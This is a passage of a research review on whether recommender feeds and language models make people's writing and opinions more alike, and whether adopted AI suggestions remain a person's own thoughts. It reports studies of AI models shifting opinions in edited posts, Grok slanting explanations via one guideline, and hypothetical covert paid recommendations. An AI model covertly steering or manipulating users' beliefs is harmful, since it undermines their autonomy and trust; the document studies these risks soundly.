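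Anderson and colleagues also found that people with varied tastes were more likely to pay for Spotify and to keep using it. Varied listening may not be the cause, but the link gives Spotify some commercial reason to avoid narrowing its users' tastes. A company whose feed makes money from clicks may not have that reason.

The content a system shows people and the content they engage with can also change in opposite directions. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) compared content chosen by an algorithm with content shared by people's contacts in a large randomised experiment. The algorithm showed people less content that was novel, meaning diverse and not a repeat of what they had already seen. But people engaged with novel content much more readily when the algorithm had chosen it, so what they engaged with was more novel overall. An auditor who looked only at the feed would have concluded that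 the algorithm was narrowing people's interests.

Lee and Hosanagar's retail experiment comes closer to showing homogenisation than any of these results, because its recommender led similar shoppers to the same products. But people who buy the same products can still hold different opinions.

### Whether opinions have converged

No experiment has shown that a commercial feed makes its users' political opinions more alike. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X mostly report averages or gaps between parties, and they find either no change or changes that don't amount to convergence.

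*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) measured the spread of opinions, though not on a real platform. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts. About 1,000 others then gave their views on several topics, saw three posts on each, and gave their views again. Three of the topics were matters of opinion: whether platforms should never remove content, whether all public bathrooms should be gender-neutral, and whether religion has been good for humanity.

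Each person received one of five feeds. A generic feed showed everyone the posts with the most votes, whether for or against. A personalised feed showed liberals and conservatives the posts their own side had liked most. A "bridging" feed showed posts that both sides had liked about equally. An "intelligence-based" feed showed people posts that the other side liked and their own side tended to skip. The last feed was random.

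Burton and colleagues then calculated how much the variance of opinions had changed. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each feed and counted how often one feed's group had done better than another's. They had expected the bridging feed to bring people closest together:

| Bridging feed compared with | How often the bridging group moved closer to consensus |
|---|---|
| Personalised feed | 65% |
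| Generic feed | 38% |
| Random feed | 35% |
| Intelligence-based feed | 33% |

A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The bridging feed beat only the personalised one, which did worse than all the others. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that bridging increased consensus "in some cases", but doesn't mention that three posts picked at random usually did better than bridging.

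These results fit the film example, in which giving everyone the same suggestions reduced the differences between people and personalisation preserved them. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* summarises another set of experiments, which found that repeated exposure often pulls people's beliefs towards the views they see. If so, people's beliefs should become more alike when a feed shows everyone the same views, and opposing camps should move further apart when it shows each camp its own.

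The evidence is thin, though. Each person saw three posts per topic in a single sitting, and the results varied a lot between topics. Each feed had only about 200 people, so the same people appeared repeatedly across the thousands of groups. The percentages also compare the feeds with one another, so they don't show whether any feed made people more alike than before.

The personalised feed also had only two versions, one for liberals and one for conservatives. Everyone in a group saw the same three posts, so opinions within each group could have become more alike while the two groups moved apart. The total variance would not reveal this, because it combines the spread within each group with the distance between them. Researchers could look for this pattern in the Meta experiments, which surveyed tens of thousands of people, by comparing the variance of opinions within each party under the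 two kinds of feed.

People rated the personalised feed's posts as the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes, so a company that chose among the five feeds by asking its users would pick this one. But it also left users furthest from agreement and did worst at helping them predict events, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

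## Whether people who use the same AI systems become more alike

A feed mostly selects from what people have written and can show each reader something different, whereas a chatbot generates its own text and tends to give similar answers to anyone who asks the same question. In the film example, giving everyone the same suggestions made them more alike, so chatbots and writing assistants are more promising places than feeds to look for convergence between people, the fifth premise.

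### Two reasons to expect it

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a research review, proposes two causes that reinforce each other. One is that language models reproduce dominant patterns, because they favour continuations that are common in their training data, which contain a disproportionate amount of text by well-off English speakers. Companies then train the models further on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the answers more helpful but less varied.

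The other cause is that many people consult the same few models. A model with conventional habits makes a writer's prose more conventional, and if millions of people use it, their prose moves towards the same conventions.

Switching to another company's chatbot may not give people much more varied ideas. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A typical chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's. When the researchers raised the chatbots' randomness settings, the answers turned into nonsense.

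The review describes homogenisation of thought as a risk, but a news release about it from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports that cognitive diversity is already shrinking worldwide. Most of the direct evidence is about texts.

### What polishing does to prose

The best evidence on style comes from the study of 880,000 texts mentioned earlier, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025). In its central experiment, the researchers had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. They then scored the originals and the rewrites for writing complexity and compared the variance of the scores.

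Rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%, and so the standard deviation by about 11% to 29%, except when Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the scientific abstracts, which raised their variance by 23%.

The rewrites kept most of the content. For 87% of them, the cosine similarity with the original was above 0.95. But such a score can miss a small change in what a text argues.

Polishing also made writers' traits harder to identify. The researchers trained programs to predict these traits from the original texts, then tested them on the rewrites. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for predicting political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, with chance at 0.49. The programs misclassified more Republicans as Democrats and more young writers as old, which suggests that polishing made the texts read more like those of Democrats and older writers. However, the programs were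 trained only on unpolished prose, so some of their mistakes may just reflect an unfamiliar style.

Outside the laboratory, Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of writing complexity fell in all three, or fell faster than before. It was already falling in the abstracts, where the decline became nearly three times as steep. The news result is the least convincing because variance dropped abruptly at ChatGPT's release, before many reporters can have been using it. The share of AI-written texts also didn't predict later changes in the news articles, though it did in the abstracts and Reddit stories.

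All of this shows documents becoming more alike, which could happen even if every author would still write exactly as before without AI.

### Stories, essays and ideas

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write short stories, some of them with plot ideas from AI. According to the summary in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extended the experiment, suggests that the similarity came from giving every writer an AI set up the same way.

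In 2024, Barrett Anderson, Jash Shah and Max Kreminski distinguished variety within one person's ideas from variety between people. According to *Echoes in AI* (2025), they found that each person's ideas were as diverse with AI help as without it, but different people's ideas were more alike. This is the same pattern as with the generic system in the film example.

By early 2026, de Rooij and Biskjaer had combined 61 measurements from 19 studies and found that using AI made people's creative work slightly more alike. Publication bias didn't explain the effect. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of their review, puts it at 0.334 standard deviations. Roughly, the average AI-assisted piece was more like the others in its group than 63% of unassisted pieces were like the others in theirs. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined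 problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip.

The average may not apply to other settings. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that researchers have tested only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

One of the earliest experiments is still the most informative about people, because it recorded which text came from the writer and which came from the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 freelance writers wrote 300 short opinion essays, a third of them alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. About a third of the text in the essays written with each model came from the model.

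| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of essays' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Similarity of the suggestions offered together | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Only the essays written with InstructGPT were detectably more alike than essays people wrote alone. Because writers accepted suggestions from both models about equally often, this result supports the idea that training a model on human feedback reduces variety.

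The phrases that people typed themselves were no more repetitive with either model than without one. The extra repetition came from text InstructGPT supplied. This is good evidence that the writers hadn't changed, at least during a 15-minute essay. The evidence on ideas is less complete, because Padmakumar and He compared writers' own points only between the two AI groups and would have missed any influence that both models shared. In Bhat and colleagues' essay logs, writers raised suggested topics slightly more often in their own words, which may reflect such an influence.

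How alike people's work becomes also depends on how much of it they hand over to AI. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote a story without AI on one day and with it on another. When AI took over the ideas and the outline, the similarity of the stories' genres rose from 0.53 to about 0.59. When people contributed to both, the similarity didn't detectably rise.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

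If models favour the habits of rich English-speaking countries, people elsewhere should have to change the most to match them. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Everyone wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the other was an email asking the boss for two weeks off. Just over half of the participants had autocomplete from GPT-4o.

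The AI's most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival. Nobody had instructed it to give American answers, and it offered Indian suggestions once the writer had mentioned something Indian.

When Indians and Americans wrote essays with autocomplete, the essays within each country became more alike, and the Indians' essays became more like the Americans'. Some Indians also described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', but they helped the Indians less. Indians edited suggestions in more of their essays than Americans did, and each suggestion they accepted sped up their writing less.

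About half the text came from GPT-4o, so some convergence was almost inevitable. The suggestions probably did not change anyone's favourite dish. A participant earning two dollars for the whole task may have accepted "pizza" because it was quicker than explaining a dosa. But anyone reading the essay would think pizza was that person's favourite food. If enough people wrote this way, Indian cooking would appear less often in the texts that teach others what people like and that companies use to train new models.

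### Essays and answers

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) show in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* that convergence isn't always a loss. They had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays under three different instructions: improve the essay, strengthen its argument, or rewrite it freely. GPT-5 then rated structural features of the essays.

The variance in how well the essays held together fell by 70% to 78%. Some of this may be good editing. If a teacher taught every pupil to connect paragraphs, their cohesion scores would converge too, and few people would object. But the essays came to vary more in their range of perspectives, and also in their depth of argument when the instructions asked specifically for better structure, counterarguments and rebuttals.

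Despite the paper's title, no student used AI in this study. The study shows how a model changes finished essays, and a student who had argued with the model for an hour might have written a quite different essay.

People also ask chatbots for facts. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study that compared 27 language models with Google. Researchers asked about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in 200 wordings and extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave at least 18.7% less diverse information than a simple Google search.

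The comparison measures the variety available to people, which may differ from the variety they take in. Someone who reads only the top search result doesn't benefit from the variety on the second page. Some variety is also worthless, since a search that returns two wrong dates for the Falklands War is more diverse than an answer with the right date. Still, people who want a range of views on marriage or racism have a reason to look beyond a chatbot.

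### When AI ideas made people less alike

Most of these experiments compare people who use AI with people who work alone. Outside the laboratory, people copy each other even without AI, so the comparison is different.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 844 volunteers, many of them recruited through a newsletter for creative professionals. Each person saw six suggested uses for an object, such as a tyre, then added one of their own. Their idea became an example for the next people in a chain of 20. In some chains all the examples came from people, while in others a few or many came from ChatGPT.

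Ideas were more diverse in the chains with many AI examples than in human-only chains, but individual ideas were no more creative. A randomly chosen chain with many AI examples would be more diverse than a randomly chosen human-only chain about 63% to 65% of the time.

In the human-only chains, ideas grew steadily more alike as people borrowed from earlier participants. In chains with many AI examples, diversity stayed roughly level because ChatGPT's ideas came from outside the chain and interrupted the copying.

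This result is compatible with the others. Copying a chatbot may leave people less varied than thinking alone, but more varied than copying the last six people who spoke. The volunteers also only saw AI ideas among human ones and didn't ask a chatbot for help, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that working with AI could reduce variety while just seeing its ideas increases it. Listing unusual uses is also the kind of open-ended task in which de Rooij and Biskjaer found less convergence.

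Researchers of cultural evolution, such as Alberto Acerbi, object more broadly that people want to be distinctive as well as to fit in. Once everyone has adopted a style, it no longer sets anyone apart, and some people abandon it. The decline in the use of "delve" in podcasts looks like an example, though borrowed arguments are harder to recognise and avoid than borrowed words. People who try not to sound like a chatbot may also end up sounding like one another if they all do it in the same way, for instance by cutting long words.

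### From edited posts to shared opinions

Similar texts could eventually lead to similar opinions, because people read what others write. Suppose the woman in the opening example drafts a mild post about closing the high street and presses a button that improves it. Her neighbours see only the improved version. LinkedIn offered such a button for more than two years.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions the posts expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts about feminism more favourable on average and posts about atheism less favourable. Models from different companies had largely similar slants.

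The researchers then built a mathematical model of a social network. In each round, every person updates her opinion:

New opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion she sees around her

Here s is her stubbornness, between 0 and 1, which works like the lasting taste in the two-equation model. The AI moves each opinion she sees a fraction k of the way towards the AI's own fixed point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

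If everyone is equally stubborn and hears from everyone else equally, the average opinion ends up moving this share of the way to the AI's point:

k(1 − s) / (s + k(1 − s))

If AI edits only some of the posts, k shrinks in proportion. Suppose opinions average 50 on a 100-point scale, the AI pulls posts toward 80, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way there. A post at 50 would move to 53 after one edit. The table shows where the average opinion settles.

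| Stubbornness | AI edits every post | Every second post | One post in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| 0.5 | 52.7 | 51.4 | 50.3 |
| 0.8 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 50.1 |

When people are easily influenced, the final shift is almost three times the bias in a single edit, because they keep reacting to edited versions of each other's reactions. The final shift is smaller than the bias in a single edit when people are stubborn. It also depends heavily on how many posts are edited, though when people are easily influenced, editing half the posts still produces well over half the shift that editing all of them would.

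The average moves in this example, but the people don't become more alike than they would have been without AI, because they all hear the same slanted average and it shifts them equally. If they belonged to two camps that never talk to each other, AI would bring the camps closer together. With a stubbornness of 0.2 and AI editing every post, camps averaging 30 and 70 would end up at about 44 and 73. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 29 because the AI is the only influence the camps share.

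In the model, people take polished posts at face value, although many readers may discount a post that sounds like AI. Everyone's contacts also stay fixed, whereas real users can unfollow people who annoy them. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a similar amplification using real network data, but they simulated people's responses. No field experiment has yet measured k and s together.

### The lock-in hypothesis

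In that network, the AI's opinion never changes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if the AI also learns from its users. They hypothesize that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with authority, and learn them again, until a whole population is confident of something false.

The mechanism is double counting. Suppose a man suspects that closing high streets ruins shops, and says so to a chatbot. The company trains the next version on such conversations, and he reads in its answer that closures often hurt shops. He takes this as independent confirmation, although the answer partly reflects his own opinion. He grows more certain, and the company trains the following version on conversations in which he expresses that greater certainty.

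In the formal model, people estimate an unknown number from their own imperfect observations and from what a chatbot tells them. A trust of 1 means treating another's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means giving its stated certainty a tenth of the weight. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in depends on a threshold:

Number of people × chatbot's trust in each person × each person's trust in the chatbot > 1

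Everyone eventually finds the right answer if trust is below the threshold. If trust is above it, the loop multiplies people's confidence every round while new observations only add to it, so they are certain to miss the right answer. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold.

A chatbot with a billion users would easily cross the threshold only if its trust in each user, meaning the weight it gives their views, stayed the same as the number of users grew. If it instead averaged their views, each user would get a billionth of the weight. The number of users would then cancel out, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. They also note that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, could pull people away from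 lock-in.

They also simulated the process in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all copies of a small OpenAI model, held opinions on topics such as population decline and consulted an "authority". The agents were not told that the authority's views were based on their own. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. This result may not apply to people, because the agents and the authority were all the same language model, and the agents were instructed how much to trust the authority. People differ in temperament and hear from friends who disagree.

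The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations on a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downwards. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

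The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People's questions are also a poor guide to their beliefs. If a student finds that a new version is good at ethics homework and sends it forty questions about Kant, the diversity of her concepts will fall even if her values haven't changed.

### Steering everyone at once

If millions of people use one system, its owner can influence all of them by changing a few lines of instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok explains other people's posts. Using X's published instructions, they asked Grok to explain posts about abortion. Its explanations supported the post's stance more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline.

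They don't show that X wanted this result. But an owner who did want it could get it the same way, and users would have trouble noticing. Each user would see only a few explanations, which could all be accurate, and would have no neutral version to compare them with. Personalisation could make the slant even harder to detect, because the owner could give each person a different argument for the same conclusion.

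Steering of this kind shifts the average opinion but needn't make opinions any less varied. Suppose opinions on closing the high street are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes for closure. If a shared assistant moves everyone up by two points, 2% of voters switch sides. This widens the margin by four percentage points, which could decide a close vote.

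## Whether an adopted suggestion is still one's own thought

Suppose the woman in the opening example accepts the suggestion about small shops, comes to believe it, and still believes it years later. The sixth premise is that she has lost something even though she is content with her opinion.

The usual argument for this has three steps:

1. A thought is a person's own only if it arose in the right way.
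2. Thoughts that people absorb from a suggestion system didn't arise in the right way.
3. So people are not the authors of the thoughts they absorb.

The argument depends on what "the right way" means. If it means that the thought began in her own head, then by the same argument very few of her opinions are her own. If it means only that she is happy with the thought, the second step is false. Philosophers have proposed several conditions between these two.

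The argument also needs a fourth step showing that lacking authorship is a loss, because it isn't always one. Hardly anyone minds having learned from a textbook that the Earth orbits the Sun. Authorship seems to matter more for judgements about what is worth wanting, whom to trust or how to vote.

### Endorsing a thought and acquiring it fairly

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from most animals in having desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. In Frankfurt's account, a desire is fully the smoker's own when he wants it to be the one he acts on, wherever it came from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Frankfurt was explaining freedom of the will, and later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. The account applies less well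 to opinions than to cravings, but the closest equivalent to a desire of one's own is an opinion that someone still endorses after thinking about it.

The standard objection is that whoever shapes a person's opinion may also shape how she judges it. If an assistant gave the woman both her concern for shops and all the arguments she uses to assess it, her endorsement is weak evidence that she thinks for herself.

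Gerald Dworkin at first also required people to identify with their desires, but later dropped this. On his revised view, a person must be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire, and to try to change it if she doesn't. He distinguished influences that improve this ability, such as education, from those that undermine it, such as hypnosis.

John Christman made history central. In his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if it meets three conditions:

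- She did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

In 2009 he changed the test to whether she would feel alienated from the attitude after reflecting on how she came to have it.

In his 1983 work on adaptive preferences, Jon Elster described one way the history of a preference can go wrong. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and, without noticing, stops wanting them. Elster did not object to people changing their tastes on purpose. He also held that if someone is free to do something or not, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it.

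An autocomplete user can type anything she likes, so her preference isn't, strictly speaking, adaptive in Elster's sense. A personal agent could come closer to creating an adaptive preference. If it never shows a man the restaurants it can't book, he may decide he never much liked them, which is the kind of unnoticed loss Lanier feared.

None of these accounts restricts what a person may believe or want. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts this approach with the view that an autonomous person must be able to revise her values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. On that view, a chatbot that helped a man see the flaws in a prejudice might make him more autonomous, even though the idea came from the chatbot.

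### A teacher's phrase, a suggested opinion and a hidden bias

The accounts agree about easy cases but not hard ones. The table applies them to four cases, the last of which comes from a short story about an earring that gives perfect advice while its wearers' brains wither. A thought is more clearly someone's own if the answers in the first two columns are "yes" and the answer in the last column is "no".

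| | Does she endorse it? (Frankfurt) | Can she question it? (Dworkin) | Would she have resisted how it formed? (Christman, 1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase from a teacher | Yes | Yes | No |
| An autocompleted view she prefers | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A secretly biased view she endorses once told | Yes | Yes, if she hears the other side | Quite possibly |
| The earring's advice | Yes, at least at first | Less and less | Depends on what she knew |

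A student who learns "correlation is not causation" from a teacher may use the phrase for forty years and forget who taught it to her, but it is still hers. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) gives an example from a single conversation. Someone at a conference has an opinion of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing but can't find the word for it. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully finishes the sentence with it.

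These cases show that a thought can be a person's own even if it came from an outside source and the person has forgotten that source. In memory experiments, people who said they had come up with a chatbot's ideas were wrong about where the ideas came from, but they may still have been right to call the ideas their own.

The autocomplete user is harder to judge, because the suggestion supplied the opinion as well as the words. Suppose she compares the suggested opinion with the vague worry she had before and prefers it. If someone explained that the program had offered the phrase because it was likely, she probably wouldn't mind. Christman's second condition is harder to meet, since the suggestion arrived before she had finished thinking. But talkative friends also offer opinions before people have finished thinking, and we don't usually conclude that those people have no opinions of their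 own.

A user's reason for accepting a suggestion matters too. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people may adopt an AI's words because they are close to what they would have said, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. If two people accept the same sentence, the one who recognises what she was trying to say has a stronger claim to it than the one who is afraid of sounding stupid.

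An opinion adopted from a suggestion is more plausibly the user's own if she would give it up should her reasons for it turn out to be bad. Finding reasons after accepting the suggestion is a weaker sign, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily found reasons for answers they had never given.

Now suppose she learns that a shopkeepers' association had paid for the assistant to mention small shops. She thinks it over and decides she still cares about them. On Frankfurt's account, the opinion is hers. On Christman's 1991 account, it may not be, because she would probably have switched the assistant off if she had known about the payment. On his 2009 account, it is hers as long as the discovery doesn't alienate her from it.

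The later version seems more plausible, because people can make a belief their own even if they acquired it in a bad way. Someone who grows up in a sect, leaves it and keeps its pacifism after years of argument is surely a pacifist in her own right. But her reflection has to draw on something besides the sect's teaching. Likewise, the woman should hear the case for closing the street from somebody who wants to close it. In the *Science Advances* experiments, the shift in people's opinions persisted after a warning about the assistant's bias. This doesn't show that they endorsed their new opinions on reflection, because a warning contains no arguments for the other side.

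Even if her opinion passes the test, she can rightly complain that the shopkeepers manipulated her. The fact that she now agrees with them does not excuse it.

### When the tool might be part of the thinker

All of this assumes that the suggestion came from outside the woman. If the software is part of her mind, the second step of the argument fails for a different reason.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the facts he needs in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a good memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argued that a process we would call thinking if it happened inside the head is still thinking when part of it happens outside. In their view, the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed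 that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked up the address.

This case is persuasive because Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily access its contents, accepts them automatically, and put them there because he consciously endorsed them. Clark and Chalmers thought this past endorsement might not be essential. They also thought the internet would probably fail the test unless someone was unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting, a description that fits many more people now than in 1998.

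*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in 2025 Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes saw a structural similarity between the extended mind and language models that retrieve stored information. But the paper itself concludes that a language model used well isn't part of its user's mind, because people should not accept its answers automatically. It instead uses the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for adaptive tools that increase what people can do but may lead to atrophy, dependency and manipulation.

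On this view, a woman who checks every suggestion is only consulting her assistant, while one who presses Tab without reading comes closer to having an extended mind. Oddly, the users critics worry about most would then have the best claim to call the software's suggestions their own thoughts. It seems more reasonable to conclude that a thought can occur in someone's mind without her being its author, as a smoker's unwanted craving does.

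Autocomplete also differs from Otto's notebook on the fourth feature, because Otto had already accepted what he reads in the notebook, whereas the sentence about small shops was new to the woman. ChatGPT's saved memories fall in between. Most of them restate what users said, but ChatGPT created nearly all of them without being asked.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think generative AI needs a category of its own. They compare older tools to clay, which influences the potter by how it yields, and generative AI to clay that anticipates the potter's movements and begins to shape itself. They coined the term "midtended cognition" for cases in which a program's contributions become part of how someone intentionally makes something, while she keeps some sense of authorship. They add that feeling like the author doesn't guarantee that the result is authentically hers.

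The extended mind thesis also does not excuse a company that secretly slants its assistant. If an assistant is part of its users' minds, slanting it in secret is more like drugging them than advertising to them. Clark and Chalmers gave no firm answer on whether Otto would believe a notebook entry that somebody had tampered with, but they suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

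### The Whispering Earring

Most real suggestions can be wrong, so it is hard to tell whether people object to losing authorship or just to bad advice. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, avoided this problem with a short story now known as "The Whispering Earring".

In Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring," a magical earring gives its wearer advice, always beginning with "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this warning, the earring never repeats it. It then advises her on major decisions, and later on what to eat for breakfast. Eventually it dictates individual muscle movements, which she carries out by reflex. Its advice always aims at her own happiness and is always better than what she would have thought of. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following it, and most became rich and loved. Priests preparing their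 bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, had wasted away.

Dworkin's account best explains what is wrong here, because near the end a wearer can no longer ask whether she wants to live like this. Similarly, on Frankfurt's account, someone with no views about her own desires can't endorse them, so her lack of regret would mean very little.

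Some of the story's first readers were unmoved. One asked why it mattered which being was living such a happy life, as long as someone was. Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and lived her life better than she would have.

In 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, returned to the argument. One had been using Claude as a diary and adviser, and was finally getting through tasks they had put off for years. This user welcomed the results but worried about the resemblance to the earring. They kept some limits, such as asking Claude for feedback on job offers but making the choice themselves.

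*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”* defends the earring. It argues that if the wearers' brains have withered but they still love their families and pursue their old goals, the earring must be storing and running their personalities, so the wearers have moved to better hardware. The essay's author takes stimulants for ADHD and thinks they help him do what he already wanted to do, without any loss of self. He asks why the earring should be different, and treats its opening warning as a kind of informed consent.

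The best reply was that the earring doesn't copy the wearer. It chooses better actions than she would, so it must choose them differently, and it will act like her only as long as that makes her happiest. It may contain an excellent model of her, but a scientist who can predict an ant perfectly doesn't have an ant inside him. Another reply compared the wearer to a chess champion who would win more games by copying a computer's moves but would play less chess.

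The defence is strongest on whether the wearer has died. But she could survive and still lose authorship of her life, so the sixth premise doesn't depend on whether she has died. The chess example is more relevant, because some goals include doing the thing oneself. A person who wants to work out what she thinks about abortion can't do that by having a device tell her, however good its answer.

The earring's warning also counts against the defence. In the story, the earring is always right, and it tells wearers that they would be better off without it. The defender suggests that the earring may only be respecting the wearer's theory of personal identity, and that someone with the defender's views might get no warning. But every wearer in the story got the warning, so all 274 would have needed to hold the same theory.

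Alexander apparently meant the parable to be about the danger of becoming too powerful oneself, not about technology that isn't truly part of a person. A Hacker News thread, *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, quotes him as saying this.

A reader in 2012 thought the withered brains made the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed "consequence glasses" instead. The glasses make healthy food taste wonderful and a swindler look like a swindler, and they add an annoying voice to a bad career move. The wearer sets their strength with a knob and makes every decision herself. The glasses are closer than the earring to a ranked feed or a list of suggested replies, because they change which options appeal to people but leave the choice to them. It is also harder to say what the wearer loses if the glasses are accurate and she controls the knob, though real feeds meet neither condition very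 well.

### Other people's ideas and software's ideas

Everyone learns to think from other people, so a critic of AI suggestions has to explain why software is worse than parents, teachers and newspapers. Defenders of autonomy have long accepted that people are social. Baumann (2008) notes that even accounts of autonomy that neglect this social dimension, such as Frankfurt's, are in principle compatible with it. AI might still differ from earlier influences in its scale, its reliance on a single source, how hidden its influence is, how it adapts to each person, and its owner's interests.

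Whether an opinion is a person's own doesn't depend on how many others adopt it. If someone holds an opinion for good reasons, it doesn't become less theirs when a million other people adopt it too.

Relying on a single source is more of a problem, because reflection requires different views to compare. A child whose parents, teachers and friends disagree has to compare what they say. Someone who takes every question to one assistant has fewer views to compare, and a second assistant may not help much if models from different companies tend to give similar answers. But relying on one source isn't new either, since many people once got most of their ideas about the world from one priest.

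An influence can be concealed because people don't notice it or because someone hides its purpose. People often don't know what shaped them, and this is as true of an accent or a childhood religion as of an opinion picked up from autocomplete. A hidden purpose is worse, because people can't allow for it as they can when they know that a salesman earns commission. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who is hesitating over the wine list when his AI glasses whisper the name of a wine. It suits the fish and the weather, and he orders it, not knowing that the producer has paid for the recommendation. He might have chosen that wine anyway, but he might also have chosen either of two others on the list.

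Adaptation isn't a fault in itself, since good teachers also adapt to their pupils. Normally it even counts in a tool's favour, because a notebook that someone has arranged to suit herself is more clearly hers. With AI, however, the company does much of the arranging. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that the company could fit a model closely to both a user's life and its own commercial aims, and the user couldn't tell which had produced a given suggestion. Adaptation also removes the bad fit that often makes people suspicious.

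The case against an AI suggestion is strongest when the suggestion serves a hidden interest and is closely adapted to the person. Ordinary autocomplete offers phrases because they are common, so accepting one is much more like picking up an expression from a colleague.

### How often people hand over their judgement

People can also give up authorship openly, by asking a chatbot what to think. Researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere measured how often this happened in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025 (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026, *Who's in Charge?*).

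They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Asking for advice doesn't count in itself, since patients sensibly defer to doctors. Losing a skill doesn't always count either, since someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on her values.

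One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Anthropic's summary gives the rates at which conversations had the potential to distort value judgements:

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
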